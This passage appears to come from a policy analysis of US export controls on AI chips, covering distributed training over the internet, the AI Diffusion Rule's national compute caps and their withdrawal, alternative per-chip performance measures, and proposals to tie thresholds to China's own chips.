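An optimizer, the algorithm that calculates how far to move each parameter, uses D to update the shared model. In the simplest case it subtracts D, which makes the new model the average of all the groups' copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives better results. Every group then continues from the updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups send 1/500 as much data as they would if they synchronized after every step.

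The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. In research cited by Epoch AI, using eight groups instead of one was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. By extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster. But a country with a few large data centers needs only a few groups, and the loss may shrink as models grow. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods work better as models get larger and in some settings outperform ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

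Their version also lets groups of chips continue without waiting for slower ones. The researchers combined two types of Google chips in one run, and the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest before the researchers added further variation. The chips spent 84% of their time on useful work when every group had to wait for the others and 100% when they didn't, while the model's average scores were about the same. A buyer with a mixture of old and new chips could use them together this way, although the experiment covered only a small model and a modest difference in speed.

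### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the largest training run so far by participants scattered across the internet. It appears to have remained the largest through late 2026. About 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips (Clark, *ImportAI 449*).

The participants synchronized every 30 steps and compressed what they sent. From each block of 4,096 values, a participant transmitted only the 64 largest changes and saved the rest to add to later rounds. Each transmitted value took 14 bits, 2 for its size and 12 for its position, instead of the usual 32 for every value in the block. This reduced each participant's contribution 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Synchronizing less often brought the total reduction to more than 4,000-fold.

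The table estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. It uses the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-V3 and a figure derived from Epoch AI for Grok 4.

| Model | Where the training took place | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, first run | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
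| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One cluster | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | Large data centers | Not public | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The similarly sized version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model trained in a data center on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6% but beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. The method works at this scale, but the run used only a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. If the compute used in the largest runs has kept growing 4.2-fold a year since Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 used more than 7,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

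In December 2025 Epoch AI found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. The B200 is far faster than an H100, so the internet runs are evidence that training can tolerate slow connections, but not that weak chips are sufficient. The multi-site experiments at Google and Nvidia are more relevant to governments and large companies, because they can lay their own fiber.

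### Why inference is easier to spread out

Different users' requests do not depend on each other, so an operator can put one copy of a model on each group of chips and send each request to a free group. The groups never have to synchronize, a failure interrupts only the requests on one group, and the operator can add slower chips without slowing down the faster ones.

Each group still needs enough memory for the model and must answer quickly enough for the user. Meeting both requirements can take many chips for a large mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek generates text for V3 and R1 on groups of 144 H800s. Zuo and colleagues describe a system that spreads R1's experts over 320 processor dies, or 160 of Huawei's two-die chips. Both systems process prompts on separate chips.

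The 910C comes closest to the H100 in memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating text. It moves about 3,200 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350. In Huawei's test, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second with R1, while users waited less than 50 milliseconds for each token. In DeepSeek's own service, each H800 averaged 1,850. The comparison is loose because a controlled test is easier than real traffic, but the two chips are in the same range.

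Each chip produces less total output when the system generates answers faster. When Huawei reduced the wait to under 15 milliseconds per token, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. Adding separate groups of weak chips serves more users but does not make any one user's answer faster.

Some of the work of building a model can also be spread out in this way. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts at problems do not have to keep pace with those that update the model, because attempts remain useful even if they come from a version of the model that is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines over the internet. Epoch AI reports that the chips generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model.

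### When higher costs are enough

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because they think a threshold is meant to raise costs and limit the supply of chips. McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind in supply. Even if it produced 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the total computing power of its output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. It could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by then, while Nvidia would produce almost 300,000 of its comparable racks.

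The cost of electricity only weakly supports this argument in China. Patel and colleagues write that the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid, and that it is short of chips, not power. If each 910C delivers 60% of an H100's performance, a Chinese developer would need about 458,000 of them, in roughly 1,200 CloudMatrix systems, to match Colossus. These systems would draw about 670 megawatts instead of 350, which a country with spare capacity can provide. The penalty is much more serious where power is scarce, because a data center with a fixed supply would get only about 40% as much 16-bit computing from CloudMatrix systems as from Nvidia's GB200s.

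The argument about supply fails if the buyer can get weak chips in large numbers from any source, including imports. By April 2025, Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s, which together have the arithmetic speed of about 195,000 H100s. The density test makes importing weak chips more expensive but doesn't limit how many a buyer can import.

Patel and colleagues report that Huawei also evaded restrictions by obtaining about 2.9 million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo. They estimate that this was enough for 800,000 of the older 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Huawei also stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. On those numbers, China had the parts for two clusters the size of Colossus, but it distributed the chips among many customers instead of concentrating them.

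Domestic production could eventually have the same effect. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was approaching a capacity of 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, although many of the chips were defective. Memory was the tighter constraint. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei has begun developing its own memory.

The number of weak chips a buyer needs depends on their intended use. A government that wants one very large training cluster can give it priority over every other customer, so it may be able to build the cluster even during a severe economy-wide chip shortage. Serving hundreds of millions of users while also running many experiments and training the next model requires many more chips.

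## Caps on the total computing power a country may import (January 2025 to May 2025)

If buyers can make up for weak chips by ordering more of them, the most direct response is to limit the total computing power they receive. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington research institute, listed such caps for individual countries among the proposals still pending in December 2024. The United States added a cap to its export rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and dropped it four months later without ever enforcing it.

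### The limits in the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country in the world. It then treated three groups of countries differently:

- Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries without a license or a limit, as long as they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
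- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, along with Macau, stayed under a presumption of denial.
- Every other country, from Poland to Yemen, received a cap.

Each capped country could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. It could raise the cap by up to 100% if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

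Small orders were exempt. A company could receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, and these chips did not count toward the national cap.

Data-center operators that met BIS's security requirements could import much more. An operator from a capped country could apply for an allowance in each country where it wanted to build. The allowance was due to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. Operators from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a worldwide approval with no fixed total. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one capped country. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

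Dividing each limit by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips the limit allows. The H100's TPP is 15,831. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) calculates that the national cap would allow 13,166 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which implies a TPP of about 60,000 per chip.

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 450 |
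| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| National cap after government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 26,300 |
| Approved operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| Approved operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 84,400 |

The White House (2025) gave the same limits in round numbers: 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 advanced chips.

BIS set the operators' allowances about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It intended the national caps to let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier." The same rule restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which BIS treated as the most advanced. At 40% utilization, the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order limit would need almost five years to perform that many operations, while the 49,900 allowed under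 the national cap would need 59 days. The small-order limit therefore kept a single buyer far from the frontier of early 2025, but the national cap did so only if several buyers shared it.

### What counted toward the cap

A country could fill its cap with 49,900 H100s, 13,200 GB300s or about 158,000 of the older A100s. A buyer couldn't get more computing power under the cap by replacing each fast chip with two that were half as fast, as long as BIS controlled both kinds.

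The cap still had the weaknesses of TPP. An H800 used up as much of the cap as an H100, although its NVLink connection is less than half as fast. An H200 used up the same amount too, but its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350. A country that filled its cap with H200s would have had 43% more memory bandwidth than one that filled it with H100s, and could have generated text faster.

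The cap also depended on a chip threshold, because BIS counted only the data-center chips that the October 2023 test had placed under a presumption of denial for China. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) points out that the H20 fell outside the cap. A country could have imported 334,000 H20s, which have the same combined TPP as the whole national cap, without using any of it.

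At the prices mentioned earlier, $12,000 to $15,000 each, those H20s would have cost $4 billion to $5 billion. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS analysis (Harithas 2025), puts the cost of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion. The H20s would have been an expensive way to get computing speed, but they would have had eight times the total memory bandwidth of the H100s. A country that mainly wanted to run models could therefore have avoided the cap easily.

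BIS also left out several groups of more powerful chips:

- Gaming chips needed no license for capped countries, even when their TPP was above 4,800.
- Chips sent to private companies for manufacturing or storage did not count, because BIS wanted to avoid disrupting supply chains.
- Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, nor did those of approved operators.

### The argument for limiting the total

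BIS presented the rule as the next step after its earlier controls, which dealt with the danger of even small numbers of chips reaching certain countries. The new rule dealt with quantities large enough to train a leading model.

A cap also leaves sellers almost nothing to gain from redesigning a chip to comply. Making a chip 1% slower only lets the customer buy about 1% more of them, whereas under a chip threshold a small reduction in TPP can remove the license requirement entirely. For example, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that Nvidia's planned B30A would offer half the performance of the top-end B300 at half the price. Under a cap on computing power, two B30As would count the same as one B300.

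The AI Diffusion Rule's cap counted only chips above the performance threshold. Chips designed to fall below it, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the cap at all, so companies still had an incentive to design them. BIS could have removed this incentive by counting every data-center chip, but it would then have had to track many more sales.

The caps were also meant to limit smuggling. Harithas describes them as an admission that the United States could not police every data center. Fewer chips in each country would mean less surplus computing power that could end up in China.

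The AI developer Anthropic was among the rule's strongest supporters. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that a worldwide license requirement would make it harder for Chinese firms to buy chips through shell companies in third countries. The company also expected the caps to keep AI data centers in the United States, where developers were short of chips. Anthropic used many such chips and stood to benefit if fewer went abroad.

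### Split orders and lost chips

Anthropic and the rule's critics agreed that the exemption for small orders was too generous. Burga of the Institute for Progress notes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the exemption had no national limit. Ten companies that each bought the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would together have received 807 million TPP, more than the national cap, without any of it counting toward that cap.

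BIS had tried to prevent buyers from splitting orders to get around the limit. It added together the orders of all companies with the same ultimate parent, excluded sales through distributors and required each buyer to certify that it was within the limit. Exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These measures work against a company that splits orders among its known subsidiaries, but they are weaker against shell companies with hidden owners. Burga says smugglers can set up such companies within days for a few thousand dollars. Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to continue with small orders but leave more of a paper trail.

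The White House defended the exemption because most chip orders were below the limit, many of them from universities and medical institutions. Anthropic wanted a lower limit and more money for enforcement. Burga proposed a limit of about 200 H100s a year in countries with a high risk of smuggling, and the full 1,700 only for chips with security features such as location verification. With a limit of 200, a smuggler would need about 250 shell companies instead of 30 to obtain a whole national cap in one year, which would be harder to organize but still possible.

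BIS planned to track imports against the caps by adding up the TPP of the chips it licensed, using the purchase orders submitted with each application. This is a practical way to count exports, but it doesn't show where a chip is a year later. BIS also intended to stop counting chips after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale." Unless BIS checked such claims, an importer could have reported smuggled chips as lost and imported replacements under the same cap.

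The transition created another gap because exports began to count toward the caps in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. Patel and colleagues could not tell how BIS would learn about shipments made between those dates.

### Allies and a fixed total

The caps applied to many countries that the United States considered friends. Harithas lists Poland, the Baltic states, Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland among them. Goujon and colleagues add that the rule divided the European Union's single market, because Germany had no cap and Poland did. They also say the rule gave capped countries no procedure for joining the group of 18.

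Harithas expected these countries to try to depend less on American technology, perhaps by building their own or by adopting open models, many of which come from China. The Diplomat (2025) also warned that the rule could have the opposite of its intended effect. Harithas conceded that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, so the predicted shift away from the United States would have been slow.

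Malaysia is a difficult case for defenders of the cap, who could argue that few capped countries needed more than 50,000 H100s and that those that did could turn to approved operators. Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data centers under construction there. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the figure for xAI's Colossus, 49,900 H100s would use about 65 megawatts, or 2% of that capacity. Almost all the rest would have needed an approved operator or chips outside the cap.

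Large American companies were in the best position to supply computing power to capped countries. An approved operator with a million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's entire cap. Patel and colleagues called this regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The government partly intended this advantage, because it trusted approved operators to keep chips secure and wanted the world's AI to run on American technology.

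Harithas also objected that the caps would shrink as chips improved, from 49,901 H100s to 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s and then 13,192 GB300s. The number of chips would fall, but their combined TPP would stay the same. The problem was instead that the cap stayed fixed while demand grew. If the training compute of leading models kept growing 4.2-fold a year, it would increase about 74-fold over the three years of the cap.

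BIS intended capped countries to fall behind in this way on training. But the cap covered both training and inference, so a country that only wanted to run more AI services would have reached the same limit. BIS raised the allowance for approved operators eightfold over the period and promised to review the limits for later years, but it left the national cap unchanged through 2027.

### Withdrawal before enforcement

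On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as its main reasons that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" with burdensome requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kharon, a firm that analyzes sanctions and trade risks, noted that these reasons matched the criticism from industry, where Nvidia was the most prominent opponent.

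BIS promised to formally repeal the rule and replace it. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the text of the regulations stayed the same in the meantime.

Because BIS never applied the caps, nobody knows how many companies would have split their orders, how many countries would have reached their limits, or whether less computing power would have reached China. The withdrawal suggests that capping friendly countries to restrict a rival causes political problems. It isn't evidence that an aggregate cap is technically unworkable, since BIS didn't mention any difficulty in counting chips when it announced the withdrawal.

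The rule's text does show how much exemptions can weaken a cap. By the end of 2027, a country could have imported 790 million TPP under its national cap, 5.064 billion through one approved national operator, and a combined 807 million through small orders by ten companies. The total is about 421,000 H100-equivalents, more than eight times the national cap, not counting H20s or chips owned by American operators.

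The rule was also not designed to test a cap on China, because it left the existing chip thresholds in place there. Chinese buyers could still order as many H20s as Nvidia would sell them. The 1.3 million H20s they had ordered by April 2025 have a combined TPP of about 3.1 billion, almost four times what the rule would have allowed Poland over three years. Quantity limits aimed at China came later, with a proposed 10 percent cap and the 50 percent shipment limit in the H200 rule of January 2026.

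## Attempts at a better per-chip measure (2025 to 2026)

A cap on total imports still requires a figure for each chip's computing power, and TPP is an imperfect measure of it. From 2025, researchers looked for more accurate measures.

Chip thresholds may be flawed because peak speed is a poor measure of a chip, or because the single chip is the wrong thing to measure. The H20 illustrates both problems. Although it has 15% of an H100's TPP, it generates text faster for one user, and a better measure would reflect this. But no measure that rates chips one at a time would have limited the order for 1.3 million H20s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this second point about the US controls, which rely on officials being able to stop buyers from combining weaker chips but provide no means of doing so.

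### Why peak speed became less informative

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared 102 Nvidia data-center chips. They found that peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 11-fold in five years, but bandwidth grows less than threefold. Memory therefore limits more of the work over time, and TPP becomes a worse guide to how fast a chip generates text.

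One response is to put the arithmetic measure on a firmer footing. The US government has changed its formula repeatedly, from CTP to APP to TPP. Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, trace these changes to the lack of a principle for comparing operations on different kinds of numbers. They propose rating a computer by how much information passes from its inputs to its outputs. For a single operation, the approximate maximum is:

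information per operation = the smaller of (total bits in the inputs, total bits in the outputs)

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits but can pass on at most 8 if the chip stores the result in 8 bits. Comparing two numbers gives only a yes or a no, so it counts for at most one bit, however long the numbers are. The chip's rating is the information per operation times the number of operations per second.

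The input side of this formula closely resembles TPP, which multiplies the rate of calculation by twice the bit length, so TPP is less arbitrary than it looks. The resemblance also means the new unit would do little to correct how TPP rates the H20. The H20 and the H100 perform the same kinds of operations, so a rating based on arithmetic would still put the H100 far ahead. Hawkins and Vuduc suggest treating memory and interconnect as further stages that information must pass through, which could reveal the bottleneck, but they do not rate any actual chips this way.

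### Adding limits on a chip's architecture

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, kept peak speed as a measure and added other features of the chip's design. The two Princeton researchers presented it at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) in June 2025. They first worked out which features the US rules limit, then searched simulated designs that comply with those rules to find the ones that run language models fastest.

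The best designs processed prompts 4% faster and generated tokens 27% faster than a restricted baseline chip. This difference is consistent with the rules, because TPP directly limits the arithmetic that prompt processing needs, while the 2022 and 2023 rules left designers free to increase the memory bandwidth that token generation needs.

Ning and Wentzlaff then tested how well different measures predict a chip's speed on real work. Designs with the same peak speed can perform very differently, and a wider range of results means that the measure leaves out more. When they combined peak speed with architectural limits, the range was up to 42.4 times narrower than with peak speed alone.

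The three chips that Nvidia designed for the October 2023 rule illustrate what "narrower" means. The H20's TPP is only about 50% higher than the L2's, but its memory bandwidth is 13 times as high. If each chip runs an 8-gigabyte model for one user, memory bandwidth limits the L2 to 38 tokens per second, the L20 to 108 and the H20 to 500, a range of about 460. Limiting memory bandwidth to 900 gigabytes per second would exclude the H20 and reduce the range to about 70, between six and seven times narrower. A 42.4-fold reduction would leave a range of only 11 tokens per second. The top of the range matters most to officials, because a company that redesigns a chip will look for the fastest design the rule allows.

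The chip feature that matters most depends on the task. For token generation it should be memory bandwidth, and a limit on bandwidth probably caused the largest reduction in the study. Prompt processing also depends on the small, fast memory on the chip, which keeps data close to the arithmetic units. Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, study how designers can trade the size of this memory against clock speed.

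Architectural limits could also replace the October 2023 rule's distinction between data-center chips and others, which depends partly on how the chips are marketed. Buyers can ignore the marketing, and Gupta and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies use Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards for AI. Ning and Wentzlaff show that a rule could instead define gaming chips by design features that make them slow at AI work, such as slower memory, which buyers cannot change.

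The researchers also wanted to reduce the cost of the rules to everyone else. In the talk *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, Ning (2025) argued that the existing limits make chips more expensive to manufacture. The density limit is an obvious cause, because designers can meet it by enlarging the die without adding performance, and larger dies contain more defects on average. A limit on memory bandwidth would not require the extra silicon.

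A combined measure is harder to design around than TPP alone if exceeding any one of its limits triggers the restriction. The October 2022 rule restricted only chips that exceeded both of its limits, so Nvidia had to lower only one figure to avoid it. BIS chose the stronger form in January 2026. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a chip qualifies for the more lenient review only if its TPP and memory bandwidth are both below set limits.

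Designers can still improve whatever the rule omits, such as memory capacity or interconnect. They can also change the architecture. The January 2026 rule counts bandwidth to DRAM, the usual kind of separate memory, so a chip that keeps the model in on-chip memory could generate text quickly despite a low score.

Features that identify one type of chip may not identify another. CSET's *A Growing Yard* describes how the controls have begun to cover central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers. Manufacturers seldom publish a CPU's peak AI speed, so exporters are unsure how to calculate it. CPUs also rarely have the high-bandwidth memory that foundries treat as a warning sign.

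Some researchers think the existing measure is good enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls technical thresholds imperfect but feasible, and argues that the October 2023 test covered the relevant chips and that smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. This is a fair description of the chips best suited to training, but it leaves out the H20, which Chinese companies legally ordered in very large numbers for inference.

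### Rating chips on real workloads

A benchmark avoids the problem of choosing features by timing the chip on actual AI work. It might record how long a system takes to train a particular model to a set quality, or how many tokens per second it generates while keeping each user's wait below a limit. The result reflects arithmetic, memory, interconnect and software together. The AI industry already uses one such set of tests, MLPerf, whose organizers update the tasks periodically. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who relied on peak figures, acknowledge that real benchmarks would give a better picture, partly because manufacturers calculate peak speed at a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly.

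The choice of task can reverse the ranking. Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with one user, a 500-token answer and prompt processing at half of peak speed:

| Prompt length (tokens) | H20 (seconds) | H100 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 11.9 |

The H20 would score above the H100 on a benchmark with short prompts but well below it on one with long prompts. A rule could use the highest score from several tasks, as BIS already does with TPP at different bit lengths, but officials would still have to predict which tasks will matter. Officials writing a benchmark in 2022 would probably have emphasized training and not anticipated the growth of reasoning models and agents, which generate far more text.

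Software also affects a chip's benchmark score. Gupta and colleagues cite tests in which an A100 trained models up to 2.5 times faster when developers switched part of the work from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, though the chip's TPP stayed the same. Under a benchmark rule, an exporter could legally ship a chip below the limit, and better software could raise its score above the limit after the government could no longer stop the sale.

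Companies normally tune their software to get the best benchmark results. An export rule based on benchmarks would reverse this incentive, because a chip with a low score could be sold in more countries. A seller could submit a chip with slow software and release a faster version after the sale, or leave customers to write their own. Something similar has happened with gaming cards. Nvidia's driver prevents the RTX 4090 from exchanging data directly with other cards, but in 2024 the startup Tiny Corp published a modified driver that removed the restriction. A test of several cards running together on Nvidia's driver would have underestimated what buyers could do with them.

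A chipmaker would therefore struggle to defeat a benchmark by cutting hardware that AI work does not need, but could easily do so by holding back performance that software can restore. BIS could run its own tests with the best available software, though it would need skilled engineers and early access to every new chip.

None of the BIS thresholds for AI chips uses a benchmark. Gupta and colleagues recommend regularly updated benchmarks of harmful AI uses, but for testing the models they want the government to train on limited hardware, not for rating chips.

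### Performance per dollar

A company that needs thousands of chips cares less about the speed of each one than about how much work it gets for its money. Performance per dollar can be written as:

useful operations per dollar = (peak speed × utilization × operating time) ÷ (purchase price + electricity + networking)

The Institute for Progress used this kind of reasoning in October 2025 to compare the planned B30A with the B300, which is twice as fast. Matching a B300 cluster would take twice as many B30A servers. The institute estimated that these would cost 1.1 times as much in total as the B300 servers, while networking would cost twice as much and energy 0.8 times as much. Servers make up about 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%, so the B30A cluster would cost 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24 times as much, even though the B30A has half the TPP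 of the B300.

The same method gives a rough comparison of the H20 and the H100. The institute puts an eight-chip H20 server at about $150,000 and 4.2 kilowatts. An H100 costs about $25,000, according to Harithas's figures. A server with eight H200s costs about ten times as much as one H200, which suggests $250,000 for an eight-chip H100 server. An H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. That figure is reasonable for an H100 server too, because the two chips use the same logic die, according to the Institute for Progress.

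The table assumes four years of continuous use, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and training at 16 bits and 40% utilization. It also assumes that both servers use the same network, priced at the institute's ratio of networking to server costs. The last row uses the theoretical maximum for the 70-billion-parameter model with 32 users per chip.

| | H20 server | H100 server |
|---|---|---|
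| Purchase price | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Networking | $67,000 | $67,000 |
| Electricity | $12,000 | $29,000 |
| Total cost | $229,000 | $346,000 |
| Training operations per dollar | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Tokens generated per dollar | 8.1 million | 4.5 million |

The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but is 4.4 times as cost-effective for training. For generating text, the H20 is 1.8 times as cost-effective as the H100. Performance per dollar therefore depends on the task as much as benchmark results do, and a rule based on it would need a separate limit for each kind of work.

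Del Sozzo and colleagues made a simpler comparison using only TPP and purchase price. The B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only 5.16 times its TPP per dollar. It has 3.54 times the H200's TPP and 2.57 times its TPP per dollar. A foreign buyer who can get H200s instead of H20s therefore gets nearly seven times the TPP per chip but only twice the TPP per dollar.

Performance per dollar is flawed as a legal test because the seller sets the price. In the example above, Nvidia could lower the H100's training performance per dollar to the H20's level by charging about $1.4 million per server instead of $250,000. A rich buyer might pay, and Nvidia could return part of the money through discounts on other products. Halving the price of the H20 server would raise its performance per dollar and shrink the H100's training advantage from 4.4-fold to about threefold, without any change to either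 chip.

Officials would also struggle to find out a chip's real price. Large buyers negotiate their own deals, and Nvidia usually doesn't publish official prices for its best chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the chips out of their price analysis because they lacked reliable figures. Electricity prices, construction costs and subsidies also differ between countries, so the same chip could pass the test in one country and fail it in another.

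A limit on TPP per dollar would also single out the wrong products. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, went on sale at $1,599 with a TPP of about 5,285, or 3.3 per dollar. An H100 data-center chip at $25,000 has about 0.6 per dollar. The limit would restrict the RTX 4090 long before the H100, unless it also took account of memory and networking.

The institute and Del Sozzo and colleagues both use performance per dollar to analyze policy. Neither proposes it as a legal threshold, and no US export rule has used it. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, proposed tying the threshold to China's own chips, but still recommended using technical figures that are "observable, auditable parameters." Officials can check a chip's memory bandwidth on a datasheet, but they cannot check its price if the seller gives a private discount.

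Performance per dollar is nevertheless the hardest of these measures to improve through redesign alone. Splitting a large chip into two smaller ones, as the B30A roughly does, barely changes the result, and removing a feature that customers do not need lowers it only if the price stays high. Because its weakness is its dependence on pricing, the measure is more useful for checking a threshold than for replacing it. Officials can use it to see how much a limit on single chips would add to a buyer's costs.

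A better measure could also help officials decide how to count a large order. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s. 2 million H200s are equivalent to 2 million H100s by TPP, but to about 2.9 million by memory bandwidth.

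## Thresholds tied to Chinese chips and the H200 rule (August 2025 to 2026)

Even with a better measure of chips, the government must decide how high to set the limit. BIS had usually based it on American products, such as the A100 in 2022 and the H20 in April 2025. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed basing it on the best chip that China makes in quantity. In January 2026 the Trump administration instead created a way to export Nvidia's H200 to China, though it was faster than any Chinese chip at the time.

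### The rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. American companies could sell chips to China only if they were at most marginally better than the best chip Chinese factories produce on a commercial scale. The limit would apply to TPP, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. Each year US intelligence agencies would assess how good China's chips were and how many it could make, and BIS would reset the limit accordingly.

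A Chinese company that buys an American chip no better than Huawei's gets little it could not buy at home, while Huawei loses a sale and the customer stays with American hardware. Limits that follow American technology can allow sales of chips better than Huawei's. Lutnick had defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, but Nvidia's fourth-best chip improves with each new generation, even if Chinese factories make no progress.

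Moolenaar's limit resembles the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues calculated for computers in 1995, which was the speed of the best machine a country of concern could get despite the controls. Moolenaar in effect proposed setting the threshold at that level or slightly above it.

A new limit that matched Huawei's Ascend 910C would raise the TPP limit for China but also cap memory bandwidth. The 910C's TPP is about 12,500, or 2.6 times the current limit of 4,800, and its memory bandwidth is about 3,200 gigabytes per second, which the H20 exceeds by 25%. Performance density would matter too, because an American chip that matched the 910C on both TPP and density would need as much silicon, even if better manufacturing could achieve the same performance with less.

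The letter combined this limit with a ceiling on China's total computing power, to prevent what Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips." China would get no more than 10% of the US total. Unlike the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, the ceiling would count China's own chips as well as imported ones:

room for imports = 10% of US computing power − computing power China already has

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed a looser version in AI Frontiers in April 2026. They assumed that the administration wanted to export chips. They would let American companies export chips that match the performance of China's widely available chips but don't exceed it. They would also aim to keep US total computing power at 8 or 9 times China's, which allows China 11 to 12.5% of the US total. They would tighten the rules over time, especially if the government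 considered exporting more powerful chips.

### Measuring what China has

Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the actual ratio of US to Chinese computing power is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The table shows how that uncertainty affects the number of additional H100 equivalents China could import under each ceiling, assuming the United States has 12 million.

| Actual ratio | China's computing power (H100-equivalents) | Room for imports at 10 to 1 | Room for imports at 8 to 1 |
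|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 1,333,000 | None | 167,000 |
| 10 to 1 | 1,200,000 | None | 300,000 |
| 12 to 1 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

Under Moolenaar's ceiling, the range of estimates covers both a complete halt to exports and the sale of 200,000 chips.

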